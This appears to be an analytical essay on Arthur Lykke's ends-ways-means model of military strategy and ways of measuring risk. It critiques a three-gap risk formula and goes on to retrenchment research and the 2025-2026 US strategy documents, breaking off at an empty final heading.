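# Risk as imbalance among ends, ways and means, and the remedies for it

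## Ends, ways, means and Lykke's tilted stool

American military planners usually divide a strategy into ends, ways and means. The ends are what the strategy should achieve, the ways are how its makers intend to use their resources, and the means are the resources themselves: people, money, equipment, time and, in some accounts, will. Arthur Lykke, an army colonel who taught at the US Army War College, popularised the division in the 1980s and defined a strategy's risk as the degree to which its ends, ways and means do not match.

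American joint doctrine published in 2018 still held that every strategy follows the logic of ends, ways and means, as Webb (2019) noted in *Rethinking Strategy*, a history of the model. The doctrine writers did not credit Lykke. Seminars at the War College regularly give their teachers three-legged stools with uneven legs, according to a professor there who spoke with Lykke in the podcast interview *Lykke's Little Three-Legged Stool (Part 2)* (Lykke, Duckenfield and Whitt, 2020).

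The vocabulary also applies outside the military. For example, a couple might have two weeks before a new dog arrives. Their end is to keep the dog in the garden. Their way is to build a wooden fence themselves over two weekends. Their means are the two of them, some tools and $600.

Lykke's military example was the Carter Doctrine, President Jimmy Carter's declaration that the United States would repel, by force if necessary, any outside attempt to gain control of the Persian Gulf. Lykke turned this policy into a military strategy in his 1989 essay, which Cerami and Holcomb (2001) reprinted in *U.S. Army War College Guide to Strategy*. The ends were to keep the Strait of Hormuz open to shipping and to defend the region's main oil fields, refineries and ports. The way was to send a rapid deployment force from the country's strategic reserves. The means were that force and the aircraft and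 ships to carry it.

In practice, people mix up the three. Harry Yarger, who also taught at the War College, offered some checks in a chapter of *The U.S. Army War College Guide to National Security Issues*, edited by Bartholomees (2010). An end is stated with a verb (deter war, promote stability), while a means is stated without one and can usually be counted. So diplomacy is a way, and diplomats are means. "Build a larger army" sounds like a means but is a way; the recruits, money and training grounds are the means. To check whether a stated end is actually a way, Yarger asks "in order to do what?" If the couple say they want a fence, the answer is to keep the dog in, which is their end.

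Some of the confusion comes from differences in level of command, because what a headquarters regards as a way may be given to the unit below it as an end. The same phrase can therefore describe an end in one strategy and a way in another.

Ways are the least settled of the three. Webb complained that Lykke described them as courses of action, methods of applying force and "strategic concepts" without explaining how these differ or how a planner would know that a concept suited the situation. Lykke warned against mistaking a concept for a whole strategy. But his own examples of concepts include forward defense (keeping troops near the place they may have to defend), and Yarger conceded that people use such names for entire strategies without stating the objectives or the forces.

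Lykke also had to argue for including means at all, because some of his readers thought that resources support a strategy without being part of it. He answered that a planner who leaves them out may end up with a strategy that the available forces cannot carry out. He thought this was normal for a long-range strategy, since part of its purpose is to work out what forces the country should build. In a strategy for near-term operations it could be disastrous, because the forces have to exist already.

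### The stool

In one of Lykke's two figures, military strategy is a level three-legged stool with national security resting on the seat. The legs are labelled objectives, concepts and resources, the War College's usual words for ends, ways and means. In the other figure, the legs are unequal and the seat slopes. Lykke wrote, "The angle of tilt represents risk", and defined risk as the possibility of loss or damage, or of not achieving an objective.

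Lykke spent a year reading strategists and listening to visiting generals and admirals who disagreed about what strategy was. He then dreamed of the stool, with an American eagle on the seat and a resources leg that someone had partly sawn off. He told the story in *Lykke's Little Three-Legged Stool (Part I)* (Lykke, Duckenfield and Whitt, 2020), the first half of the same interview. According to Webb, two army journals rejected the essay in about 1981, Lykke included it in the 1982 course reader he edited, and one of the two journals, *Military Review*, published it in May 1989. Lykke credited the underlying formula to a talk General Maxwell Taylor gave at the War College in 1981, but Webb could find no record of the visit.

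A three-legged stool illustrates risk better than a chair would. A chair with one short leg rocks, but a stool with one short leg keeps all three feet on the floor and leans, slightly or steeply. The lean represents risk, so risk in this model is a matter of degree. It also depends on the relative lengths of the legs. Three short legs hold the seat as level as three long ones, so a modest aim with a modest budget is no riskier than a grand aim with a grand budget. A carpenter can level a sloping seat by lengthening the short leg or trimming the long ones.

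The timber for the couple's garden fence turns out to cost $900. Their end (keeping the dog in) and their way (building a wooden fence) haven't changed, but their means are now $300 short, so the stool tilts.

Lykke also doubted the means in the Gulf, questioning whether the United States had enough transport aircraft and ships to move the force in time. Buying more could take years, too long for a strategy that had to work immediately. He suggested changing the way instead, to forward defense, with more American forces stationed or deployed in the region.

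Lykke also wrote the idea as a sum, strategy = ends + ways + means, which is best read as a list. Webb pointed out that the sum and the stool contradict each other. A sum still has a total when one term is removed, but a stool falls down when it loses a leg.

Earlier writers had used only two legs, ends and means. John Collins, whose primer on grand strategy appeared in 1973, traced risk to discrepancies between ends and the resources available for them. James Holcomb, in his own chapter of the Cerami and Holcomb volume, thought Lykke's separate leg for ways a small but important improvement, because a strategist can have a clear end and ample means and still choose a bad way to use those means to reach it. In Holcomb's example, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's administration wanted the Soviet missiles out of Cuba and had the forces it needed. But it had six broad options: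 do nothing, apply diplomatic pressure, approach Castro in secret, invade, bomb, or blockade the island. Holcomb argues that the stool tilts differently under each option, although the ends and means stay the same.

The example is persuasive, but the stool illustrates it poorly. A budget can sensibly be called too short, but that word doesn't describe whatever was wrong with invading Cuba to remove the missiles. For ways, "balance" has to mean something closer to fit, which the drawing can't show.

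### Yarger's restatement

Yarger restated the model in words that rely less on the stool metaphor. A strategist must answer three questions: what to do, how to do it, and what resources it takes to do it that way. Nobody can say what resources an end requires until someone has chosen a way, because a wire fence and a brick wall can keep in the same dog but cost very different amounts. Required means are the resources needed to pursue a given end in a given way. The couple's required means are $900 only as long as they insist on wood.

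Risk, in Yarger's version, is the gap between what the strategist wants to achieve and the concepts and resources available for achieving it. Bartholomees's collection has Yarger's list of the possible responses to a gap, and there are four:

- **Add resources.** The couple borrow $300.
- **Use a different concept.** They string wire between posts, which costs less than timber.
- **Change the objective.** They fence off a third of the garden and keep the dog in that.
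- **Accept the risk.** They build as much fence as $600 buys and hope that the dog does not find the end of it.

Adding resources, using a different concept and changing the objective are remedies in the ordinary sense, because each alters a leg of the stool to close the gap. A strategist who accepts the risk changes none of the legs and goes ahead knowing the gap is there. Perhaps for that reason, some versions of the list leave out acceptance. A Military Strategy Magazine essay criticizing how mechanical the exercise has become lists only three usual moves, which are scaling down the ends, increasing the means and introducing new ways.

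Lykke did not list accepting the risk as an option, but his essay has implications for who may choose it. He held that the armed forces have a duty to work out whether a strategy carries risk, and how much, and then to tell the country's civilian leaders "clearly and forcefully." An officer who notices the imbalance and carries on without reporting it has not accepted the risk in this sense, because the decision belongs to civilian leaders, who were never told.

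### Three tests

Planners use the stool alongside three tests of a strategy: suitability, feasibility and acceptability. Yarger cited a 1979 article by Henry Eccles, of the Naval War College, for these tests. They partly solve the problem with "short" ways, because each test compares one leg with another, so planners don't have to imagine a leg's length.

An action is suitable if its success would produce the effect the strategist wants. Judging suitability means checking the ways against the ends. Suppose the couple plan a fence one metre high, which they can afford and can build in a weekend. If the dog can jump a metre and a half, that fence is unsuitable, however much money they have. In the missile crisis, it was unclear whether diplomatic pressure was suitable, because it might not get the missiles out.

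An action is feasible if the available means are enough to carry it out, so a test of feasibility compares the ways with the means. The $900 fence fails this test, and Lykke's rapid deployment force might too if it lacked the ships and aircraft to carry it. The common objection "we can't afford it" is a judgement about feasibility.

A strategy is acceptable if the importance of the effect justifies the cost. This test compares the means with the ends, and it also involves the way, which largely determines the cost. The couple could raise the missing $300 by cancelling their summer holiday. The fence would then be suitable and feasible, but they might still decide it was not worth giving up the holiday.

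These pairings come from the wording of the questions. Yarger's own bracketed labels tie suitability to the objective, feasibility to the concept, and acceptability to the resources and the concept together. The labels do no harm, but they obscure how a failed test shows the strategist where the mismatch lies. More money may rescue an infeasible plan but not an unsuitable one, because it would only fund more of something that does not work.

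However, the tests as Yarger worded them lead to yes-or-no answers, while the stool's tilt is a matter of degree. Two plans can both pass as feasible even if one has money to spare and the other will run out if a single delivery is late. Lykke gave planners no clear guidance on judging how far the stool tilts, as a writer for the Australian Army Research Centre observed, and others have since proposed formulas for it.

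### Level, but not safe

Lykke and Yarger differ on whether a strategy can be free of risk, although their definitions seem the same and War College teaching treats Yarger's as a restatement of Lykke's. If the angle of tilt is the risk, a level stool has none. Lykke wrote as though planners could achieve this. He told them that the legs must balance, and in the Gulf example he asked what it would take to keep the stool level. Yarger wrote that in a competitive world there are never enough resources, or a clever enough concept, to assure complete success, and so "there is always some risk".

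Neither Lykke nor Yarger was entirely consistent about whether a balanced strategy still carries risk. Lykke described risk as the possibility of loss or of not achieving an objective, which applies even to a level stool, since a well-matched plan can still fail. Yarger introduced the four responses by saying that an unbalanced strategy carries a corresponding risk unless the strategist adjusts the legs, which strongly suggests that adjusting them would remove the risk.

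The definitions also differ on whether surplus means create risk. In the drawing, a means leg that is too long tilts the seat, as does one that is too short. Holcomb quoted the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart making a similar point, that an excess of means relative to ends can do as much harm as a deficiency. But if risk is a gap between what the strategist wants and what is available to get it, surplus means leave no gap, and it is hard to see why they should count as risk.

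Suppose the couple borrow the $300 and build the full wooden fence, high enough and on time. Ends, ways and means now match, and the plan passes all three tests. Their risk, measured by the angle of the stool, is zero. But the dog could still get out into the road if a post rots or a visitor leaves the gate open.

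## Measuring the imbalance

Lykke drew the angle of tilt but never explained how to read it. The writer who made this criticism for the Australian Army Research Centre also proposed a way to measure the angle in *Risk Management in Theatre Strategic and Operational Planning*, an *Australian Army Journal* article. The proposal's arithmetic is unsound, but its flaws suggest a simpler measure that works.

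### Three gaps

Three legs make three pairs: ends and means, ends and ways, and ways and means. The writer treats each pair as a possible mismatch and adds up the mismatches to get the total risk:

risk = |E − M| + |E − W| + |W − M|

E, W and M stand for ends, ways and means. The vertical bars give the size of a difference, whichever number is larger, so |3 − 9| and |9 − 3| are both 6.

Aspirational risk is the gap between ends and means, when the commander wants more than the resources can achieve. Japan ran this risk when it attacked the United States in 1941. Its leaders knew they could not win a long war and that a war would probably last for years.

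Design risk is the gap between ends and ways that arises when the chosen method is wrong for the aim. In the Peloponnesian War, Athens sheltered behind its walls and raided the enemy's coast by sea, but in the writer's view it could win only by defeating Sparta on land.

The gap between ways and means is called menu risk, after the diner who orders a dish that costs too much. Between the world wars, France's promises to its allies called for offensive action against Germany, but by 1930 its army could no longer mount an offensive.

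Design risk and menu risk closely resemble failures of suitability and feasibility. Aspirational risk is less like a failure of acceptability. Both compare means with ends, but a plan fails the test of acceptability when the end is not worth the means, and it carries aspirational risk when the means are not enough to achieve the end.

The writer considers aspirational risk the most common of the three types and divides it into over-reach and under-reach. In over-reach, the ends exceed the means, as in Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union. In under-reach, which the writer calls rare, the means exceed the ends, as in the American invasions of Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989, where large forces pursued modest aims.

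The article also names two results of growing gaps. In "strategic wobble", the imbalance makes policy shift about, but the strategy survives. In "strategic collapse", the imbalance is so severe that the strategy fails and damages the policy resting on it. The writer offers these terms to help judge how much risk is acceptable. But the article gives no threshold between them, so a planner may not know which one a strategy faces until it has collapsed.

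### The ten-factor score

Although the formula contains three subtractions, the writer measures risk with something like a questionnaire rather than by subtracting. To assess aspirational risk, a planner lists actions that might narrow the gap between ends and means, by reducing the resources needed or finding more of them. The planner then judges each action likely (+1), uncertain (0) or unlikely (−1), and adds up the scores.

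Suppose a navy has orders to escort merchant ships through a strait for six months. The job takes 20 warships and the navy has 14. The planner considers ten actions, all of kinds that the article suggests:

| Possible action | Judgement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Escort only oil tankers | Likely | +1 |
| Spread the convoys over a longer period | Unlikely | −1 |
| Protect the narrowest stretch first and add the rest later | Likely | +1 |
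| Postpone the night escorts | Uncertain | 0 |
| Take warships from other duties | Likely | +1 |
| Borrow warships from an ally | Uncertain | 0 |
| Recruit a new ally | Unlikely | −1 |
| Bring reserve warships into service | Likely | +1 |
| Overspend the budget | Uncertain | 0 |
| Use fuel and repair yards in nearby ports | Likely | +1 |
| **Total** | | **3** |

With ten factors, the total can run from −10 to 10, and the writer divides that range into five bands:

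| Total score | Aspirational risk |
|---|---|
| 7 to 10 | Almost non-existent |
| 3 to 6 | Low |
| −2 to 2 | Moderate |
| −6 to −3 | High |
| −10 to −7 | Dangerous |

The navy's risk is therefore low, but the planner reached that verdict without using the numbers 20 and 14. If the navy had only four warships and the ten judgements stayed the same, the score would still be 3 and the risk still low. This is because the score counts how many remedies are probably available and doesn't measure the size of the gap they have to close.

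It also leaves out how much each remedy would contribute. Escorting only tankers might solve the whole problem by cutting the requirement from 20 warships to 12, while bringing the reserve into service might add one old frigate, but each earns one point.

The negative scores are harder to justify. The writer says an unlikely factor widens the gap because it implies that the plan will need more resources or have fewer of them. But if the navy fails to recruit a new ally, it still has 14 warships and needs 20, so the gap is unchanged. If the planner deletes the two unlikely ideas from the list, the total rises from 3 to 5, even though the navy has and needs the same number of warships as before.

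The ten-factor article's bands are also uncalibrated. In *The Challenges of Managing Strategic Risk*, Galvin and Rouse (2018) argue that defense organisations need a common framework to calibrate their assessments before anyone can trust the words "high" and "low". They also warn that a numeric scale may look more precise than a verbal one without informing decision-makers enough to justify the extra work. The ten-factor article describes many past campaigns but doesn't score them to see whether the ones with low totals failed more often. The total also doesn't express the probability of failure or the harm that failure would do, which Galvin and Rouse note that security planners usually combine when they assess risk.

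The exercise is more useful as a checklist. It requires a planner to consider the possible remedies before the plan is carried out, and to judge whether each is likely to happen. The writer suggests similar lists for the other two gaps, with questions such as whether commanders can measure their progress (for design risk) and whether technology could replace some of the people (for menu risk).

### Why the formula overlooks the ways

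The formula can be tested with any three numbers on a single scale. If the ends are 9, the ways 6 and the means 3, then aspirational risk is 6, design risk is 3 and menu risk is 3. The total is 12, twice the difference between the highest and lowest numbers.

The total is always twice the distance between the highest and lowest values. The formula adds that distance to the middle value's distances from the highest and the lowest, which sum to the same amount.

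Changing the ways does not always reduce total risk. If the planner finds a way that needs fewer resources and W falls from 6 to 4, menu risk drops from 3 to 1, because the way is now closer to what the means can support. But design risk rises from 3 to 5, so the total is still 12. Any value of W between 3 and 9 produces the same total. If W starts outside that range, at 11 for instance, the total is 16, and moving W inside the range lowers it to 12. Only a change in the ends or the means can reduce it further.

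So by this formula a planner can never close a gap between ends and means by changing the ways, because switching to a way that needs fewer means always brings an equal loss in how well the way serves the end. That is sometimes roughly true, since a cheaper fence can be a worse one. But wire may hold the dog as well as wood, in which case the couple could save their plan by switching to wire. Lykke himself suggested changing the ways in the Persian Gulf.

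The twice-the-distance result depends on putting the three gaps on one scale. A defender could reply that they were never supposed to share one and that a planner should judge each separately, but then the minus signs in the formula would be meaningless. Aspirational risk would also still be redundant, because if the chosen way would achieve the end, and the means are enough to carry out that way, then the means are enough for the end.

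An endnote to the article lists the formula's assumptions, including that any interaction among the three risks is likely to be secondary. But if ends, ways and means are measured on a single scale, any two of the risks determine the third, because the gap between ends and means is the sum of the gap between ends and ways and the gap between ways and means.

### Units, weights and surpluses

Choosing the numbers is harder than adding them up. In the navy's plan, the end is a safe strait, the way is a system of convoys and the means are 14 warships. The end and the means are in different units, so one can't be subtracted from the other. To put them on the same scale, a planner has to estimate how many warships it would take to make the strait safe, and the answer depends on the way. Convoys might take 20 warships, while clearing the coast of missile batteries might take 8 and a landing force.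 Because the number for the end depends on the way, E and W can't be separate entries in the sum.

The writer also gives the three risks equal weight because Lykke treated the three legs as equally important. The couple might score each gap from 0 to 10. One fence plan scores 2 for each gap because it is slightly over budget and slightly flimsy. Another scores 0 for aspirational risk, 6 for design risk and 0 for menu risk because they have plenty of money but have chosen a fence that only reaches the dog's knees. Both plans total 6, even though the flimsy fence will probably hold the dog for a while and the dog can step straight over the other. The totals don't show this difference because a plan's good scores can offset a fault that is bad enough to ruin it.

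The absolute value also makes a surplus count the same as a shortage. If the couple had $1,200 for their $900 fence, the formula would assign them the same risk as if they had $600. It would also rate invading Grenada with a surplus of means as risky as invading the Soviet Union with an equally large shortage.

The writer has reason to worry about surpluses. Spare means tempt commanders to take on unplanned tasks, which is known as mission creep, and a force that could have done more has in a sense been wasted. These are real problems, but they are different from running out, and spare means are useful when something goes wrong, just as the couple's extra $300 would pay for a new post if one rotted.

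### The shortfall

The article's discussion of menu risk offers a better measure, a grid adapted from the business professor Heinz Weihrich. It sorts strategies by whether the available means are high or low and whether the chosen way demands many or few of them. The worst combination is low means and high demand. The article puts Germany's Ardennes offensive of December 1944 in this category, because a ground offensive consumes a great deal and the German armies were already short of supplies.

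Both sides of this grid use the same unit. A planner can compare the tanks a plan needs with the tanks an army has. The trouble is that "high" and "low" are too coarse to show which number is bigger. When means and demand are both high, the writer can conclude only that there may be menu risk in future. Actual quantities settle the question by subtraction:

shortfall = required means − available means

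Required means depend on both the end and the way. The couple's wooden fence costs $900 and they have $600, so their shortfall is $300. If they chose a $500 wire fence instead, their shortfall would be −$100, meaning they would have $100 to spare.

This measure avoids the faults of the three-part formula. It uses the same unit as the means, such as dollars, warships or days. The ends and ways determine the required means, so a better way reduces the shortfall. Because the formula keeps the minus sign, it distinguishes a surplus from a shortage.

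It does take more work, because the planner has to describe the way precisely enough to estimate the means it requires. Nobody can make that estimate for Lykke's "forward defense" until somebody decides how many troops will go to which bases. The way also has to pass the suitability test first. No amount of knee-high fencing will keep in a dog that can jump it, so that plan has no required means to calculate.

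Many plans require calculating the surplus or shortage of each kind of resource separately. In Lykke's Gulf example, extra soldiers would not have made up for a lack of aircraft and ships to carry them. In such cases, the worst shortage can stop the plan no matter how large the other surpluses are.

The seriousness of a shortfall also depends on how large it is relative to the total requirement. Being 30 warships short is much worse if the plan needs 40 than if it needs 400. But the proportion alone doesn't determine how much harm the shortage will do, because only some ends are worth achieving in part.

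### Three regions and 60 units

A country wants to defend three regions against invasion. Each region needs a garrison of 30 standard military units, such as battalions, and the army has 60. The end is to hold all three regions, the way is to station a garrison in each, and the means are the 60 units. This requires 3 × 30 = 90 units, so the shortfall is 30.

The government can remove this shortfall by changing the ends, the ways or the means. It can give up one region and defend the other two, which together need 60 units. The generals can find a way to defend each region with 20 units instead of 30, perhaps by fortifying the mountain passes, so that all three need 60. Or the government can raise another 30 units.

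| Plan | Regions | Units per region | Required | Available | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 3 | 30 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Scale back the ends | 2 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Change the ways | 3 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Add means | 3 | 30 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Change the ways and add means | 3 | 25 | 75 | 75 | 0 |

The last row combines two partial remedies. Modest fortifications reduce the requirement to 25 units per region, or 75 in all, and the government raises 15 more units. The effects of such remedies can be added together because each reduces the difference between the units required and the units available.

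If the government accepts the risk instead, the shortfall stays at 30. The army could put 20 units in every region, two-thirds of what each needs, or it could fully garrison two regions and leave the third empty while still promising to defend it. The second option places troops where they would be if the government had scaled back its ends, but the government still intends to hold the third region.

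The three-part formula gives the wrong answer for the same figures. Let E be 90, the number of units the three regions first seemed to need, and let M be 60. Under the original plan W is also 90, and the risk is 30 + 0 + 30 = 60. When the generals find a way that needs fewer units, W falls to 60, and the risk is 30 + 30 + 0 = 60. The measured risk is unchanged, even though the army can now defend every region with the troops it has. To get the right answer, the planner would also have to lower E to 60, because the same end now takes fewer units. E and W would then be the same number, and the formula would give twice the shortfall.

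The example is deliberately simple. The three regions are equally valuable, everybody knows exactly how many units each one needs, and the invader doesn't react to where the army puts its troops.

### Webb's objections

Webb raised two objections to the logic of Lykke's model that apply even before anyone tries to measure the stool's tilt. One is that Lykke never explained the contradiction between describing strategy as a sum and describing it as a stool.

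A sum can't detect an imbalance. Ends of 9, ways of 6 and means of 3 add up to 18, and so do three legs of 6, although the first stool leans steeply and the second is level. The Australian article combines the stool with Lykke's sum without saying so. It takes the idea of mismatch from the stool, then cites the sum to justify adding the three risks. That justification doesn't hold, because even if a strategy were the sum of its parts, its risk wouldn't necessarily be the sum of the gaps between them.

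Webb also cited Richard Berkebile's criticism that the terms of Lykke's sum overlap too much for anyone to tell how much each contributes to the result, a problem statisticians call multicollinearity. The problem is severe in the three-part formula because, on a single scale, the largest of its three gaps always equals the sum of the other two.

How much this matters depends on whether anyone treats the formula as actual arithmetic. Lykke probably didn't. According to the essay in Military Strategy Magazine, he presented ends, ways and means as questions for a strategist to ask rather than variables to plug in, and in his 2020 interview he told Duckenfield and Whitt that the stool "was never meant to be the be-all and end-all". His readers have sometimes applied the formula more strictly. A writer for the Modern War Institute, at West Point, recalled showing a draft strategy to a senior officer,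 who wanted a clearer ends, ways and means analysis. The writer thought little of the formula but included it.

Webb's other objection is more serious, because it can't be resolved with better arithmetic. The stool directs attention to whether the parts of a strategy match each other, but Webb argued that a strategist could balance the legs and still not achieve the objective. He also thought the model risked separating war from its purpose, which Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian military theorist, had warned against. Even a defence of the model in War Room, the War College's online journal, includes the concession that it leaves out important considerations about the adversary and about adapting to uncertainty.

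The objection applies to the shortfall as well. A shortfall of zero means that the army has the troops its planners think it needs for the end they have written down. The planners may have underestimated the requirement or written down the wrong end. The second mistake is easy to miss because changing the end is one way to reach zero. If the government gives up a region, its plan balances, with 60 units required and 60 available. But if that region grows most of the country's food, the government may still lose the country.

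## Scaling back the ends

The bluntest way to scale back ends is to drop one, as a government does when it gives up a region. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Note 1-18, Strategy* (2018), planners whose means fall short can also limit an end or delay it "until more favorable conditions exist". With finer distinctions, this remedy has five forms, and they differ in their effects on the army that has 60 units and needs 90 to hold three regions.

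If the government drops the third region, the requirement falls to 60 units. The government could instead lower the standard in all three. Perhaps 20 units can't stop an invasion of a region but can hold its main roads for a month while diplomats seek a ceasefire, which also brings the total to 60. Fortifying the mountain passes gave the same total, but the fortified army could hold each region for good. Because a more efficient way and a lower standard can produce the same total, planners have to write down the standard before they calculate the requirement.

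Narrowing the scope means keeping the standard high but defending less. The army might defend two regions and, in the third, only the main port, which needs 10 units. It would then need 70 units in total and still be 10 short.

Delaying a commitment changes when the army needs the units. If the government promises to defend two regions now and the third in two years, it needs 60 units now and 90 later. The delay works only if the government raises 30 more units in the meantime or the threat fades.

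Pursuing the ends in sequence doesn't help this army, because the first garrison has to stay when the second region's turn comes. It helps when a job can be finished and most of the troops can move to the next one. Suppose rebels held the three regions, and retaking each one took 30 units for a year, then 10 to keep order. Retaking all three at once would take 90 units. Retaking them one at a time would take 30 in the first year, 40 in the second and 50 in the third, so an army of 60 could do it.

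| Form | New end | Units required | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hold three regions | 90 | 30 |
| Drop an end | Hold two regions | 60 | 0 |
| Lower the standard | Delay an invader for a month in all three | 60 | 0 |
| Narrow the scope | Hold two regions and one port | 70 | 10 |
| Delay | Hold two regions now and the third in two years | 60, then 90 | 0, then 30 unless the army grows |
| Pursue in sequence | Garrison the regions one after another | 90 once all are garrisoned | 30 |

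*Risk Management in Theatre Strategic and Operational Planning*, the article that proposed the ten-factor score, gives the Paris Peace Accords of 1973 as an example of a lowered end. The United States accepted a less comprehensive settlement with North Vietnam than it had first sought. It had once demanded that North Vietnamese troops leave the South when American troops did, but the accords let them stay. The United States got its last troops and its prisoners of war home, and North Vietnam conquered the South two years later. The accords therefore look like a success only if the end was to leave, rather than to secure a South Vietnam that could survive.

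The article uses the Pacific island campaign of the Second World War as an example of phasing. American forces attacked the Gilbert Islands in late 1943, the Marshalls in early 1944 and the Marianas that summer. They could use many of the same ships each time, and captured islands gave them airfields and anchorages for the next attack. Sequencing reduced the means required and added means as the campaign went on. American commanders also dropped some ends entirely by bypassing strongholds such as the Japanese base at Rabaul.

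Scaling back an end reduces risk only if nobody commits the freed resources to a larger one. Hitler's postponement of the invasion of Britain released aircraft and troops, which he then used in the Balkans and the Soviet Union.

### The Lippmann gap

Walter Lippmann, an American newspaper columnist, applied the same idea to foreign policy. He argued in 1943 that a nation must keep its commitments within its power, with a comfortable surplus of power left over. In 1988 the political scientist Samuel Huntington published "Coping with the Lippmann Gap", an essay in *Foreign Affairs* about the United States in the late Cold War. His term "Lippmann gap" is still used for an excess of commitments over power.

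Planners can miss a shortfall if they check one commitment at a time. Suppose a country has an army of 60 units, and a separate office plans the defence of each of its three regions. Each office needs 30 units, so it reports that its plan is feasible. Each report is correct, but defending all three regions at once would take 90 units, 30 more than the army has.

A government might reasonably bet that the wars it could face won't all happen at once. Insurers make the same bet when they sell more cover than they could pay out in a single day. So the number of simultaneous wars a country prepares for is an end it can scale back, and American planners have argued about that number for more than thirty years.

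The commitments Lippmann describes are also harder to reduce than a private aim, because other people rely on them. An ally may have built its army around the promise, and a rival may see weakness if the promise is withdrawn.

### Great powers that cut back

In *Graceful Decline?*, MacDonald and Parent (2011) studied what happens when great powers retrench, or pull back their commitments as their relative power falls. Many scholars expected retrenchment to demoralise allies and invite attack. MacDonald and Parent ranked the great powers by their share of the world's economic output since 1870, and counted a case of "acute relative decline" whenever a power lost a place in the ranking for at least five years. They found 18 cases.

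*Resurrecting Retrenchment*, their Belfer Center summary for policymakers, reports that between 11 and 15 of the 18 declining powers retrenched, a range that presumably reflects borderline cases. Six of the 15 later recovered their former rank, while none of the three that failed to retrench did. War broke out near the change of rank in at most four cases. Declining powers were also 26% less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state. Powers that declined faster cut back more.

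The comparison between 40% and zero is weaker than it sounds, because the zero comes from three cases. If the six recoveries were distributed at random among the 18 cases, there would be about a 27% chance that none of the three non-retrenchers recovered. There have also been fewer than 18 great powers since 1870, so some appear more than once and the cases aren't independent. The comparison also uses the generous count of 15 retrenchers. Under the strict count of 11, any recoveries among the four borderline cases would count as recoveries without retrenchment.

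The study also does not isolate the effect of scaling back ends. MacDonald and Parent's idea of retrenchment includes relying more on allies and restraining military budgets, as well as renouncing commitments. A budget cut on its own makes a shortfall worse because it reduces the means. The restraint was also often mild. The average declining power's military spending rose by 2.2% over five years, compared with 8.4% for the others, while its military personnel fell by 0.8%.

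Recovering a place in an economic ranking is also an odd measure of success for a foreign policy. A power can move up because a rival collapses, and the ranking doesn't show what happened to the regions that power left. According to the theory of Kyle Haynes, another scholar of decline, whether a retreat is wise depends heavily on who takes over. Haynes argues that a declining state should start to withdraw earlier where a compatible successor is willing and able to keep order, and withdraw faster from regions that matter less to its security. In *Retrenchment and Regional Tradeoffs*, Parent described the theory as real progress, despite some qualms about the details.

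The fastest-falling powers cut back most, so the retrenchers were probably in more trouble to begin with, yet the only powers that recovered were among them. This likely bias strengthens the study's case. The evidence supports reasonably well the claim that cutting back is common and usually not ruinous, but only weakly the claim that it restores a power's rank.

MacDonald and Parent later wrote a book on retrenchment, which covers 16 cases rather than 18. According to Defense One (2018), they attribute prompt and proportionate retrenchment to states' desire to stay solvent, which is close to what Lippmann had demanded.

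### The American strategies of 2025 and 2026

In 2011 MacDonald and Parent advised the United States to shift burdens to its allies and to put Asia ahead of Europe and the Middle East. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) follows much of that advice, although it puts the Western Hemisphere first. It defines a strategy as a realistic plan connecting ends and means, and dismisses American strategies since the Cold War as "laundry lists of wishes or desired end states". It says earlier leaders overestimated what the country could pay for. It argues that "to focus on everything is to focus on nothing", so the country should choose which ends to pursue.

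Some of the choices are real reductions:

| Area | Ends dropped or narrowed | Ends kept or added |
|---|---|---|
| The world | Permanent American domination | Stopping any other country from dominating |
| Western Hemisphere | None | Keeping outside rivals' forces out, and key assets out of their hands |
| Asia | Drawing China into a rules-based order through trade | Preventing a war over Taiwan and keeping the South China Sea open |
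| Europe | American leadership of its defence; endless NATO expansion | Stability with Russia; reviving Europe's "civilizational self-confidence" |
| Middle East | Nation-building; pressing Gulf monarchies to reform | Keeping the Strait of Hormuz open and Israel secure |
| Africa | Spreading liberal ideology; long-term American presence | Trade, investment and settling some conflicts |

But the remaining list is long. The White House first spends twelve paragraphs on what the country wants overall, including the world's strongest economy, most powerful military and most robust industrial base, and a restoration of "spiritual and cultural health". It then lists five "core, vital" foreign interests. The section on means lists advantages, such as alliances, natural resources and the courage of the American people, but gives no estimate of what any end would take, so nobody could calculate a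 shortfall from it.

Anthony Cowden, a writer on naval strategy, made a related complaint in RealClearWire's *On the 2025 National Security Strategy* (2025). Cowden liked the strategy's focus on ends and means but found that it mixes up ends and ways and doesn't address risk at all. For example, it lists Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system, among the things the country wants. Cowden would have made freedom from missile attack the end and Golden Dome something that might contribute to it. This matters for scaling back because a government that has made a weapon its end can't easily consider whether something cheaper would do.

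The *2026 National Defense Strategy*, from the Department of War (formerly Defense), applies the same approach to the armed forces. It says that a strategy must "practically correlate ends, ways, and means". Its first priority is to defend the homeland and its second is to deter China. Allies are to take primary responsibility for defending Europe, the Middle East and South Korea, with "critical but more limited" American support. The department hopes this will solve what it calls the simultaneity problem, the possibility that several opponents attack at once in different parts of the world.

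*The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, an analysis by Mark Cancian and Chris Park for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares the new strategy with a 1993 review. That review set the standard that American forces should be able to fight and win two major regional wars at the same time. The new strategy still provides for two conflicts but assigns the second to allies.

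That narrows the end for the United States but not for the alliance as a whole. If the three-region government leaves the third region to a neighbour, its own requirement falls from 90 units to 60, but the third region still needs 30. If the neighbour has only 10 to send, the neighbour now has a shortfall of 20.

A critique from the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, credits the department with admitting that the United States is overextended. But it notes that the strategy also promises to counter lesser threats, which "must not be ignored", and that this amounts to a plan "to do everything with different adjectives". The strategy doesn't specify what happens if the allies don't build the forces. The critique argues that the department should have stated that the Indo-Pacific would come first in that case, so that allies knew what they stood to lose.

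Cancian and Park found no force sizes or future budgets in the strategy, and asked why a country handing so many missions to allies needs a larger defence budget. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) also wanted at least a hint of what carrying out the strategy would require. Cancian and Park acknowledged that a classified version may contain a good answer, since recent public defence strategies have been summaries of longer secret ones.

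### Ends lowered only on paper

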